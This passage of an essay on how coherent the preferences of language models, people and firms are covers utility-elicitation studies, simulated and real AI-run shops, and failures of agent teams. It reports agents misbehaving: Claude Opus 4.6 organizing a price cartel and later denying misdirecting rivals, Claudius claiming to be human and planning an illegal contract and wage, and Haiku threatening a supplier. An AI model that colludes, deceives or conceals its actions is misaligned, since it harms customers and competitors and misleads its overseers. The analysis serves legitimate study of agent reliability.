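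Khan and colleagues report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. This matters most for the finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny this preference when asked outright, and they take the forced choices to reveal its hidden values. But if the two methods give different answers, the model breaks the same rule as people who choose one option and put a higher price on the other, which is that preferences should not depend on how they are elicited. It is then unclear why the forced choice should count as showing the model's true preference.

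*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the idea of a single ranking more directly. Suppose a model picks A over B 80 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time. If it has one ranking and equally noisy valuations of everything, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. All the models tested broke this rule too often for chance to explain. This rules out one ranking with equal noise, but Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own variance, which allows a single ranking to break the rule if the valuation of C is much noisier than the others. The paper proposes instead that a model holds several rankings and uses different ones at different times. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) supports this with its finding that a model's ranking of countries shifts with the context in which someone deploys it.

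### Memorized problems and imitated answers

Models have probably read about these tests. The disease problem appears in textbooks and many articles, often with the percentages of students who chose each program and an explanation of why switching is a mistake. A model may reproduce the bias if it remembers the percentages, or avoid it if it remembers the explanation. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) tested three chatbots on such a problem, and all three switched. When the researchers retested Google's Bard in August 2023, after an update, it no longer did. The new version may have become more consistent in general or may just have learned this problem.

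Chandramouli and Gernand say that they cannot test whether the models had seen their scenarios. The disease problem supplied a quarter of the answers under each wording, so it alone can account for at most 25 percentage points of any gap between the wordings, and every model's gap was larger. But the other three problems have the same structure and similar numbers, so a model could recognize the pattern without having seen the particular story. Ge and colleagues used gambles similar but not identical to the classic ones, which makes memorized answers less useful, but a model could still recognize the type of gamble.

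A model can also imitate people on a new problem, because it can learn from human writing how people usually choose. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found signs of this in models from 2024 and earlier. On six questions about preferences, larger and newer models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six, and Claude 3 Opus to four. On ten questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, larger and newer models tended to be more accurate. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings moves models toward human preferences, while more data and computing power help them with facts.

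*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests for imitation with a bias that no model can have read about. The experimenters told models that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were worth the same, but that people had preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. They then let the models choose between a lottery that paid in either currency and a sure amount in one of them. A model that accepts less because the payment is in Tenits has copied people's mistake at its own expense. The paper attributes such biases to copying.

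Models can also make rational choices when instructed to. Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility theory, which made their answers modestly more rational. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro played a student who wanted the most budget-friendly option, and price alone predicted every choice it made. Its choices were perfectly consistent because of that instruction. A reasoning model's consistency may similarly depend on treating a gamble as a mathematics exercise, and it may not calculate averages in a task that doesn't resemble one.

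Imitation can't explain everything, because the models' mistakes often differ from people's. In the study by Ge and colleagues, the highest correlation between any leading model's choices and people's was only 0.42. When they replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past results, such as 15 payments of $100 and 5 of nothing, people's choices came closer to maximizing the average payoff, while the conversational models' choices moved much further away. Always picking the first option is not a typical human mistake either. The models' framing effects look the most like people's, at least in their direction.

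### From answers to actions

A model may not act on a preference it states on a questionnaire, even if the preference is genuine. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a Boston museum, and compared the answers with the utilities from their forced choices. Although the models only had to name a choice, the largest ones named their highest-ranked option just over 60 percent of the time, and smaller models did so less often. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* goes further and reports a "utility-behavior gap" in models whose choices had fitted a single ranking very well.

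An agent at work also differs from a model that answers one question in a new conversation. It can reread its earlier decisions, notice a conflict and do calculations, which should make it more consistent. But it also has to keep to a purpose over hundreds of steps, which none of these tests requires. Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing this when they inserted their questions at ten points in records of software work and found that the utilities hardly changed. This is evidence that technical material doesn't disturb a model's stated preferences, but not that those preferences influenced the software.

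## Language-model agents running a business, alone and in teams

Running a shop requires an agent to keep to one purpose over hundreds of steps. People and firms do the same work, which makes it easier to compare agents with them. Researchers have given the job to language-model agents (models that run in a loop with tools and memory), first in a simulation and then in real shops. Some agents worked alone, and others had managers or colleagues that were also agents.

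### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had nine models each run a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds products and wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email and sets the prices. It also instructs a sub-agent that simulates the physical work of filling the machine and collecting the cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the price, the weather, the day of the week and the choice of goods.

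An agent can see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of one), but it can save notes and look them up. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

Each step is easy, so the hard part is keeping going. Backlund and Petersson call the ability to do this "long-term coherence". It is closest to coherence as the pursuit of a single fixed goal, since the test doesn't check whether an agent's choices fit one stable ranking.

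Each model had five runs, and one person did the task once, for five hours. Some of the results were:

| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Average day when sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 (end of run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 |
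| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 |

Sonnet earned far more than the person on average, but Sonnet and o3-mini each had a run in which they sold nothing. The person got through only 67 simulated days and was still selling at the end, so o3-mini's slightly higher average doesn't show that it was the better manager. The person made only one attempt, which can't show how much people vary. The person thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they tried, which is plausible but untested.

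These models are now several generations old, and their scores matter mainly as a record of how agents failed. Most of the failures began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent told its sub-agent to fill the machine that morning. The goods didn't come until later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error, which the agent could have resolved by waiting a few hours.

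In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent instead wrote to an executive team that didn't exist, announced that the business had closed, and then found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account. It reported this to the FBI as a financial crime. When the system prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and the matter was now one for law enforcement. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of using them. Haiku checked for a delivery once, too early, and then threatened the supplier with legal action every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. Few runs recovered. In one that did, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure, but much later noticed the date on an old email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

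Sonnet's messages to the FBI are more logical than they look, because a continuing charge would be improper if the business had closed. The agent drew reasonable conclusions from a false belief, rather like the people in Arkes and colleagues' example whose views on HIV were coherent but wrong. It failed by not checking the belief, and then by giving up its goal with $476 of the original $500 left.

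Lack of memory doesn't seem to be the cause. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its history had outgrown the 30,000-token limit, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a longer memory than with a shorter one. Even the best runs were wasteful. In the most profitable one, Sonnet worked out that it sold more on weekends, but it kept ordering new goods when it already had stock in storage.

### The scores of 2026

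Andon Labs has since replaced the test with a harder one. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the machine for a full simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders, and the score is its bank balance at the end of the year. In September 2026 the leaderboard, again averaged over five runs, included:

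| Model | Average balance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | ± $373 |

The highest score has risen by about $822 a month. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas in the original test every model used them much less after about 120 days. The two tests' dollar figures are not comparable, but the early collapses were evidently not a permanent feature of language models. Andon Labs once estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, and even GPT-6 Astra is still far below that. The gap is probably due more to weak bargaining and planning than to a lack of persistence.

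A model can also be predictable without being especially good. GPT-5.6 Terra's margin is 5 percent of its balance, compared with 19 percent for Opus 5, yet Opus 5 earns about 50 percent more.

There are now other tests like *Vending-Bench*. *AutoVend* (2026), which has agents run vending machines at several sites, lists tests set in online shops and a supermarket. It also makes the fair criticism that a final balance alone reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

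In another version of Andon Labs' test, the Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

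These agents did bad things while consistently pursuing the goal in their instructions. Hägele and colleagues expected future failures to look more like industrial accidents, and the Arena is weak evidence against that. It is weak because the instructions tell the agents that only their final balance counts, and because an agent that treats the simulation as a game may behave differently with real customers.

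### Claude's shop in the Anthropic office

Anthropic worked with Andon Labs to give an agent the same job in Anthropic's lunchroom. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes two phases. In the first, which Anthropic made public in June 2025, an agent named Claudius used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to run a small shop. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post also titled *Project Vend*, lists the agent's tools, including notes, web search, control of prices and a way to talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system.

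Claudius lost money. It quoted low prices without checking what items cost, gave discounts and free goods to anyone who asked, and sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss after employees talked it into stocking them. For a time it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius".

The pricing mistakes differed from Sonnet's breakdown in the simulation, since a breakdown happens in some runs and not in others. Claudius gave way to customers repeatedly, so its error was mostly what Hägele and colleagues call bias, and averaging several runs would not have removed it. Anthropic suspects that the error came from training the model to be helpful, which made Claudius act like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Claudius had two goals, to make a profit and to please people, and nobody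 had told it how to weigh them.

In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the shop largely stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin, and it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had made several changes:

- It replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5.
- It gave Claudius customer records, a web browser, reminders, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering.
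- It made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request.
- It added a second agent, Clothius, to make T-shirts and other custom goods.
- It added a third agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive.

Anthropic counts the compulsory check among the changes that helped most. The quoted prices and waits went up, but both were more realistic. The company commented that "bureaucracy matters", since a checklist records what an organization has learned from its mistakes. Firms likewise require a new sales clerk to look up the cost before quoting a price. Clothius also succeeded, with many of its products making a decent profit. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its work was clearly separate from that of Claudius, which could concentrate on food and drink.

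The chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped much less. It set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the whole price instead of part of it. Seymour granted nearly nine in ten requests for lenient treatment of customers and refused more than a hundred. Some mornings the staff found that Seymour and Claudius had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic's explanation is that the two agents ran on the same model and so had the same blind spots.

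The effects of these changes can't be separated, because Anthropic made them over the same months and also wrote better prompts. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which would have helped the shop's finances even with the old agent.

The improved shop was still easy to fool. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius believed him, but took the vote to be for the job itself and announced that a man called Mihir had won it. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* then tested their own shop, with one agent as shopkeeper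 and another as chief executive. The shop started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. According to Futurism, it ended in financial ruin.

Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses in 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where Luna, an agent based on Claude, manages two human employees. Luna received $100,000 and a lease at $7,500 a month, enough for about 13 months of rent if none of it went to wages or stock. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that a Stockholm café run by an agent called Mona was doing good business two weeks after it started. Neither story is strong evidence of how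 well agents run businesses, because many new shops lose money under human managers, a café run by an AI attracts curious customers, and no person ran either business for comparison.

### Why teams of agents fail

Claudius and its colleagues were a small firm. Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied why such teams go wrong, using records of seven systems in which several language-model agents work together. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of each group, from a version of the study based on more than 200 records:

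| Group | Share of failures | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 42% | The task or an agent's role is unclear, or the agent disregards it |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Agents withhold information, ignore one another or drift from the task |
| Verification | 21% | Nobody checks the result properly |

Much of this also happens in human offices. Nokia's middle managers withheld information too, but out of fear, whereas an agent may simply have left a fact out of a message. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models won't be enough to remove these failures, because even able people fail in a badly structured organization. The shares don't establish this, because they only show where things went wrong with the models of the time. A better model might ask about an unclear task or notice a missing fact under the same structure.

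A later version of the study covers 1,642 records, which a language model sorted. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which reports this figure, also explains how errors travel. One agent's output is the next one's input, so a mistake that nobody checks can pass down the whole chain. With invented numbers, suppose five agents work in sequence and each does its part correctly 95 percent of the time. The chance that the final result is correct is:

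0.95⁵ = 77%

If a check after each step catches and corrects four-fifths of the mistakes, each step fails 1 percent of the time, and the chance that all five steps succeed rises to 0.99⁵ = 95%.

Having agents check one another's work helps only if they check the right thing. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that estimated probabilities and made mistakes that human committees also make. In one team, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident answer without verifying that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, the agents criticized one another's estimates, and the pressure to agree silenced a minority that was right.

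All these agents worked for the same user. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries* (2026) examines teams whose members serve different people and hold private information. Some of their failures can't arise in an ordinary team, and an act loyal to one person may count as a failure for another. Such a team is closer to the firm that Cyert and March described, a coalition of groups with different goals.

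### When several agents beat one

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The teams were organized as follows:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
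- Coordinator: one agent divides the work among the others and checks what they send back.
- Discussion: the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- Hybrid: a coordinator directs the agents, which can also message one another.

A team had the same total computing budget as a single agent. The table gives the average success rate for single agents and two of the team types, with some figures worked out from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report:

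| Task | Single agent | Independent | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Discussion did best on web research (35 percent) and office tasks (66 percent). Across all tasks and team types, the average effect of using a team was almost exactly zero.

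The results at the two extremes differ because company analysis is easier to divide among agents than the Minecraft tasks are. One agent can read the news about a company while another reads the official filings and a third studies the operations. A single agent with the same budget has to look at each source in turn and doesn't get far with any. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences of steps. To build a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks on a grid and crafts the item. A team with a coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, so only the third agent did anything useful. The team used its budget on messages about these three steps.

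Larger teams also need more messages. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of turns T that a team of n agents takes:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten, so each agent's share doubles from about 8 to 16. The figure for ten is an extrapolation. The share grows because each new member is one more that all the others may have to consult. Kim and colleagues think that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient size at about eight agents for building web applications. However, it measures the text that each agent generates, and a team whose agents generate little text can still do poor work.

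Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. The rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on software and command-line work, but each set had only 20 problems. It has exceptions, such as the office tasks, where discussion helped even though single agents already succeeded 63 percent of the time. Its statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. The effect behind the rule was no longer reliable when the researchers accounted for results on the same set of tasks being related. The finding that teams do better on tasks that single agents do well was still reliable, but it is unsurprising.

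### How errors spread under each structure

The best-known numbers from the study concern errors. Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' records how far mistakes multiply within each type of team, with a single agent as 1:

| Structure | Error amplification in the records | Failures of coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 0% |
| Discussion | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 12.4% |
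| Coordinator | 4.4 | 1.8% |

The 17.2 estimates how much extra work independent agents' mistakes cause, not how much more often those agents fail. When Kim and colleagues compared the share of tasks that teams and single agents failed, the ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The amplification figures also did not help predict which teams succeeded once Kim and colleagues took account of other measures, such as efficiency.

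There is better evidence that a coordinator catches some kinds of mistake. Single agents left out information they had already established in 16 to 25 percent of cases and contradicted themselves in 12 to 19 percent. With a coordinator, those rates were 8 and 9 percent. Independent agents did about as badly as single ones, because nobody compared their work. Hybrid teams had the most supervision and contact, but misunderstood messages and duplicated assignments far more often than the others.

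A coordinator made the agents more consistent with themselves, but the team did no better or did worse on five of the six sets of tasks. Either contradictions weren't holding those agents back, or removing them took effort that the task needed, as happens in a firm that sends every decision through a committee.

### How far organization makes up for incoherence

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) argues that engineers should borrow from the study of organizations. It notes that growth helps firms up to a point and then hurts them, and predicts the same for groups of agents. The evidence for borrowing is much stronger for some practices than for others.

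Procedures have the best record. The ones that worked in Claudius's shop showed the agent a fact when it needed it, such as what an item had cost. This helps for the same reason as giving a doctor both the survival and the mortality rate, which is that neither the agent nor the doctor has to notice that something is missing. A similar rule, requiring an agent to check its storage before deciding that a delivery had gone astray, would have prevented most of the early breakdowns in the simulation.

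How well supervision works depends on whether the supervisor can notice what the worker can't. When an insurer has a second underwriter review a quote, it gets a second opinion. Seymour Cash, the supervising agent, mostly repeated the opinion of Claudius, the agent it supervised, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Using a more capable supervisor may not solve the problem either. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on web research, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than the reverse.

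Division of labor seems to help agents less than it helps people. A firm hires an accountant because its engineers lack the training and the time. Agents that run on the same model all have the same training, and when a job is divided among them, each sees only part of it. Dividing the work still helps when the parts are separate, as with T-shirts and snacks or news and filings. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, teams also had to share one agent's budget, whereas a firm that hires three more people gets three more people's hours. Teams with a larger budget might have done better.

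In the vending machine simulation, single agents learned to get through a year without a manager or colleagues. Newer models scored higher with much the same tools, so most of the improvement in keeping to a goal probably came from the models. People, by contrast, are about as inconsistent as they were a century ago, and nearly all the progress since has been in their institutions.

The real shops also relied on human institutions. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven office vending machines whose agents make all the business decisions, though the company may help with ordering and restocking for a fee. At Anthropic, employees stopped the onion contract and the illegal wage, and the people running the project had to put Seymour back in charge after Mihir's election. None of these problems was on a checklist, because people don't write rules for a snack shop that cover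 things like onion futures. A human shopkeeper might not have known the law either, but would probably have questioned a colleague's plan to lock in the price of 400 pounds of onions.

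## How incoherent people and firms reach large goals

The people and firms in the earlier cases mostly did well despite their inconsistencies, with Nokia's phone business as the main exception. Many of the inconsistencies affected close comparisons, such as two bets of nearly equal value, or comparisons that nobody made, such as two underwriters' prices for one client. Errors like these rarely stop a doctor from treating patients or a company from selling chips. But some of the losses were large, and small ones can add up. Four conditions seem to have kept the inconsistencies from doing more damage.

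### Consistency at the level that matters

Intel's speeches and research plans contradicted what its factories did. This did limited harm because managers assigned factory space by a single measure, and the factories determined what Intel could sell.

An agent can also have inconsistent preferences about how to reach a single goal. Arkes and colleagues cite a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) of an animal trying to survive the winter. The animal can feed in a safe place with little food, or in places with more food but some risk from predators. Over a wide range of energy reserves, its best choices for survival are circular, with place B chosen over A, C over B, and A over C. An animal that ranked the places consistently would be less likely to survive the winter.

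This explanation can become empty, because after almost any success someone can find a level at which the agent was consistent. Naming the level in advance makes it more useful, and a reasonable choice is the decisions that commit money, staff or equipment. By that standard Intel was consistent and Nokia was not, since Nokia's leaders kept asking for a touch-screen phone while the company moved staff away from its operating systems. But American life-saving programs were inconsistent in these decisions and still saved hundreds of thousands of years of life, so something else must have helped.

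### Few opponents who exploit inconsistency

People who reverse their preferences between bets lose money only if somebody trades against them, and competition among traders may limit those losses. A monopolist could exploit a consumer whose preferences are inconsistent over time, but Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive market no such consumer makes a series of trades that simply leaves her with less.

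Their theorem doesn't cover the bets, but the bets show how competition can protect people. A lone trader makes $2 a round from the woman who buys the $ bet for $5 and sells the P bet for $3. If the trader has rivals, they can expect a profit on the $ bet at any price above its average payout of $3.85, so they will undercut each other until the price is close to that. They will also bid up the P bet to about $3.86. She then loses almost nothing, even though her preferences haven't changed. In the arbitrage experiments, subjects could trade only with the experimenter, so those experiments probably overstate what a similar person would lose in a busy market.

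The protection is incomplete. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) add that when trading is costly, exploitation becomes plausible if people misjudge their own future behavior. For example, a man may take a free trial because he wrongly expects to cancel it. Competition also hurt the insurer whose underwriters disagreed, and its clients didn't need to know they were exploiting an inconsistency.

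There is little evidence on what happens when an opponent is trying to win. Arkes and colleagues looked for harm from framing effects and found only some experiments on negotiation, with mixed results. Negotiators who saw the stakes as gains usually reached more settlements, but those who saw them as losses could earn more jointly. In any case, a lack of opponents explains ordinary competence better than great achievement, because a person who sets out to become president or take over an industry will have rivals who study their weaknesses.

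### Correction from outside

Physicians are as easily swayed by framing as other people, but they work with guidelines, colleagues and standard forms. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much a standard form can help. In 2003 Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave 27 judges and other jurists the files of two rape cases that relied on DNA evidence. Some files gave the accuracy of the DNA test as conditional probabilities. Others gave counts, such as how many people in every 100,000 would match the sample without being its source.

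| | Conditional probabilities | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly estimated the chance that the DNA was the defendant's | 13% | 68% |
| Found the defendant guilty | 45% | 32% |

The sample was small, but 127 law students showed the same pattern. The two formats are logically equivalent, so whether a defendant goes to prison may depend on which format an expert witness uses. A court that always required counts would make its judges more consistent and more accurate without training them.

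Outside pressure can also push people toward the wrong goal. A Virginia physician named Merenstein followed the medical evidence, which gave no sign that detecting prostate cancer early with the PSA test saves lives. He explained the test's benefits and harms to a patient, who declined it and later died of the disease. The family sued, and Merenstein's residency program had to pay a million dollars. He then began recommending the test to every male patient. His advice became uniform, but its purpose was now to prevent lawsuits rather than to do the best for the patient. In one survey, 93 percent of American physicians in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits admitted to practicing defensively.

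Sohl-Dickstein suggests that firms' internal rules may direct many people toward a more coherent goal than any of them could pursue alone. He suggests testing whether institutions that have survived longer are more coherent than others of the same intelligence. But the underwriters show that belonging to an organization is not enough to make people consistent. Rules correct only the conflicts that somebody has noticed, and the underwriters' company did not know how much they disagreed.

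### Enough slack to absorb waste

The American life-saving programs had little of any of these advantages. No common rule governed the spending, and nobody corrected the overall pattern. They still achieved a great deal because the country was rich enough to spend heavily on them. Tengs's figures imply that they saved between 48 and 60 percent as many years of life as the best use of the money would have, depending on how much of the money was actually spent.

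An organization with a large enough budget can therefore survive while wasting about half of it. Waste that doesn't threaten the organization can still harm other people, such as those who died for lack of a cheap screening test. Slack can also run out, as it did at Intel when the price of memory collapsed.

### Capability multiplied by coherence

Sohl-Dickstein's formula multiplies an agent's total capability by the share it applies coherently, so spare capability can make up for incoherence. An agent with 10 units of capability and a coherent share of 80 percent achieves 10 × 0.8 = 8, while one with 100 units and a share of 30 percent achieves 100 × 0.3 = 30. The smaller agent would achieve more only if the larger agent's share fell below 8 percent.

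The formula treats the rest of an agent's effort as idle, but some of it may work against the goal. In the café whose owners both wanted to keep it open, his discounts canceled her price increases. Subtracting such effort changes the result:

| Total capability | Toward the goal | Idle | Against the goal | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 100 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 5 |
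| 100 | 30 | 30 | 40 | −10 |

All three large agents apply 30 percent of their capability to the goal, but one of them achieves less than the small agent and another does more harm than good. Nokia's phone business had some of this problem. Engineers who built demonstrations that faked progress wasted their own time and also misled senior managers, who made plans based on what they had seen.

The formula also assumes that effort adds up smoothly. This is roughly true of saving lives, where half the effect still saves many people, but a bridge that reaches 30 percent of the way across a river is useless, and so is a mostly finished computer chip. Sohl-Dickstein proposes measuring effective capability directly in experiments, which would avoid guessing the share.

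### Whether strong coherence is unnatural

No person or firm in these cases had one unchanging goal that settled every choice. DragonGod's *Contra “Strong Coherence”* takes this as a sign that general intelligence does not work that way, and treats values as influences that depend on the situation. For example, evolution favored animals that left more offspring, but mammals also came to value play, friendship and love for their own sake, and each of these affects them at different times.

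DragonGod accepts that such an agent will try to avoid plainly wasteful choices. Someone who cares about both dogs and diamonds may put a price on each to avoid wasting money that could have bought more of both, but they need not judge everything else in life by that price. One commenter adds that agents will tend to fix the conflicts they notice among things they care about, but won't turn themselves into maximizers of a single utility function, because doing so would go against their present values. DragonGod asks another critic whether he would take a pill that made him such a maximizer, which most people would presumably refuse.

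The cases support the claim that strong coherence is unnecessary, at least for what people and firms have achieved so far, but they are much weaker support for the claim that it is unnatural. A Go program consistently selects moves to win, though only on a board. Another commenter points out that a designer could put any mind in a loop that checks each plan against a fixed goal. The resulting system might be slow and unwise, but the cases of the Dutch savers and Intel don't show that it is impossible.

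### Mice, people and long tasks

Defenders of coherence reply that every large human achievement took sustained, consistent effort. They also say that coherence comes in degrees and that people have more of it than mice. That comparison seems to contradict Sohl-Dickstein's survey, in which scientists ranked more intelligent creatures as less coherent.

The contradiction largely disappears if the two sides are using different standards of coherence. A commenter on the survey suggests the terms "relative coherence" and "absolute coherence". Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could, and absolute coherence is the agent's ability to put many parts together. A mouse may use its few abilities almost as well as possible, which would give it a larger share in the formula than a person has. A person who builds a house wastes a lot of effort but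 still has the larger product, because they coordinate thousands of actions over a year, which a mouse could never do.

Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that large goals need persistence. Long real-world projects meet unforeseen obstacles, and an agent that turns to something new at each one will seldom finish. An agent that reliably finishes such projects must therefore keep returning to its target whatever gets in the way. Soares calls this behavior "wanting" in the behaviorist sense, and makes no claim about what the agent feels. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, he says, but people might start to say it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

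Soares thinks the point is almost a tautology, and says that this kind of wanting is a matter of degree. One of his examples is people who hunt an animal to extinction and then keep trying to eat well by finding something else to eat.

Intel's recovery fits the argument, since the manufacturing reform Lécuyer describes took years of sustained effort. Nokia fits too, because its chief executive kept returning to the touch-screen phone but the company as a whole did not.

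Intel's earlier failure is a harder case because the company's persistence was a mistake. When its memory business ran into trouble, Intel tried harder to save it. Its leaders in 1984 did not see memory as only a means to profit, though one can argue that it was. Persistence helps when an agent keeps its goal and drops means that no longer work, but it may not be clear at the time which is the goal and which is the means.

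The persistence also doesn't have to belong to any one mind. Soares mentions a long series of novels with foreshadowing as a task that AI did badly in 2023. A commenter answered that a writer can decide on the ending, write it down, and use that note to plant hints. Generations of builders can likewise finish a cathedral by following the plans, even though those who start it won't live to see it completed. Each mason may only want his wages, but the project as a whole still "wants" the cathedral in Soares's sense.

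The argument also doesn't show that an agent needs a single goal. As noted in a critical review of Soares's essay, people can want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and integrity can win when the two conflict. Soares himself says that an agent may end up wanting a tangle of things that happened to go together in its past. His example is that people invented birth control, which shows that they were never aiming to have as many descendants as possible.

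### When repair costs more than it saves

Another view is that an agent can leave some of its incoherence alone without losing much. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* says the pressure to become coherent may often be too weak to matter. Finding and removing conflicts takes effort that the agent could put toward its goals.

Suppose the agent with 100 units could raise its coherent share from 30 to 50 percent. If the repair takes 20 units, the agent has 80 left and achieves 80 × 0.5 = 40, which is better than 30. If the repair takes 50 units, it achieves only 50 × 0.5 = 25 and is better off without the repair. But if the agent only has to make that 50-unit repair once and the improvement lasts, it achieves 25 in the first year and 50 in every later year, for a total of 75 after two years instead of 60. An agent with very long-term goals therefore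 has more reason to repair itself than one that needs results this year.

People cannot fully repair their incoherence. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances, or 3,000 beliefs in all. Checking every pair for conflicts takes 3,000 × 2,999 / 2 = 4,498,500 comparisons. They say this would take more than six years of eight-hour days at one second per pair, but the correct figure is about 156 days. Their point still holds, because checking pairs would miss circular preferences, which involve at least three options. The 3,000 items form about 4.5 billion groups of three, and checking those at the same speed would take more than 600 working years.

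Coherence can also make an agent's predictions worse. Arkes and colleagues discuss simple rules for comparing two options on the most important feature, and on the next feature only if the first doesn't settle the choice. These rules can produce circular choices, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, but with limited data and in environments that suit them, they are likely to give better predictions than rules that weigh every feature and never produce circular choices.

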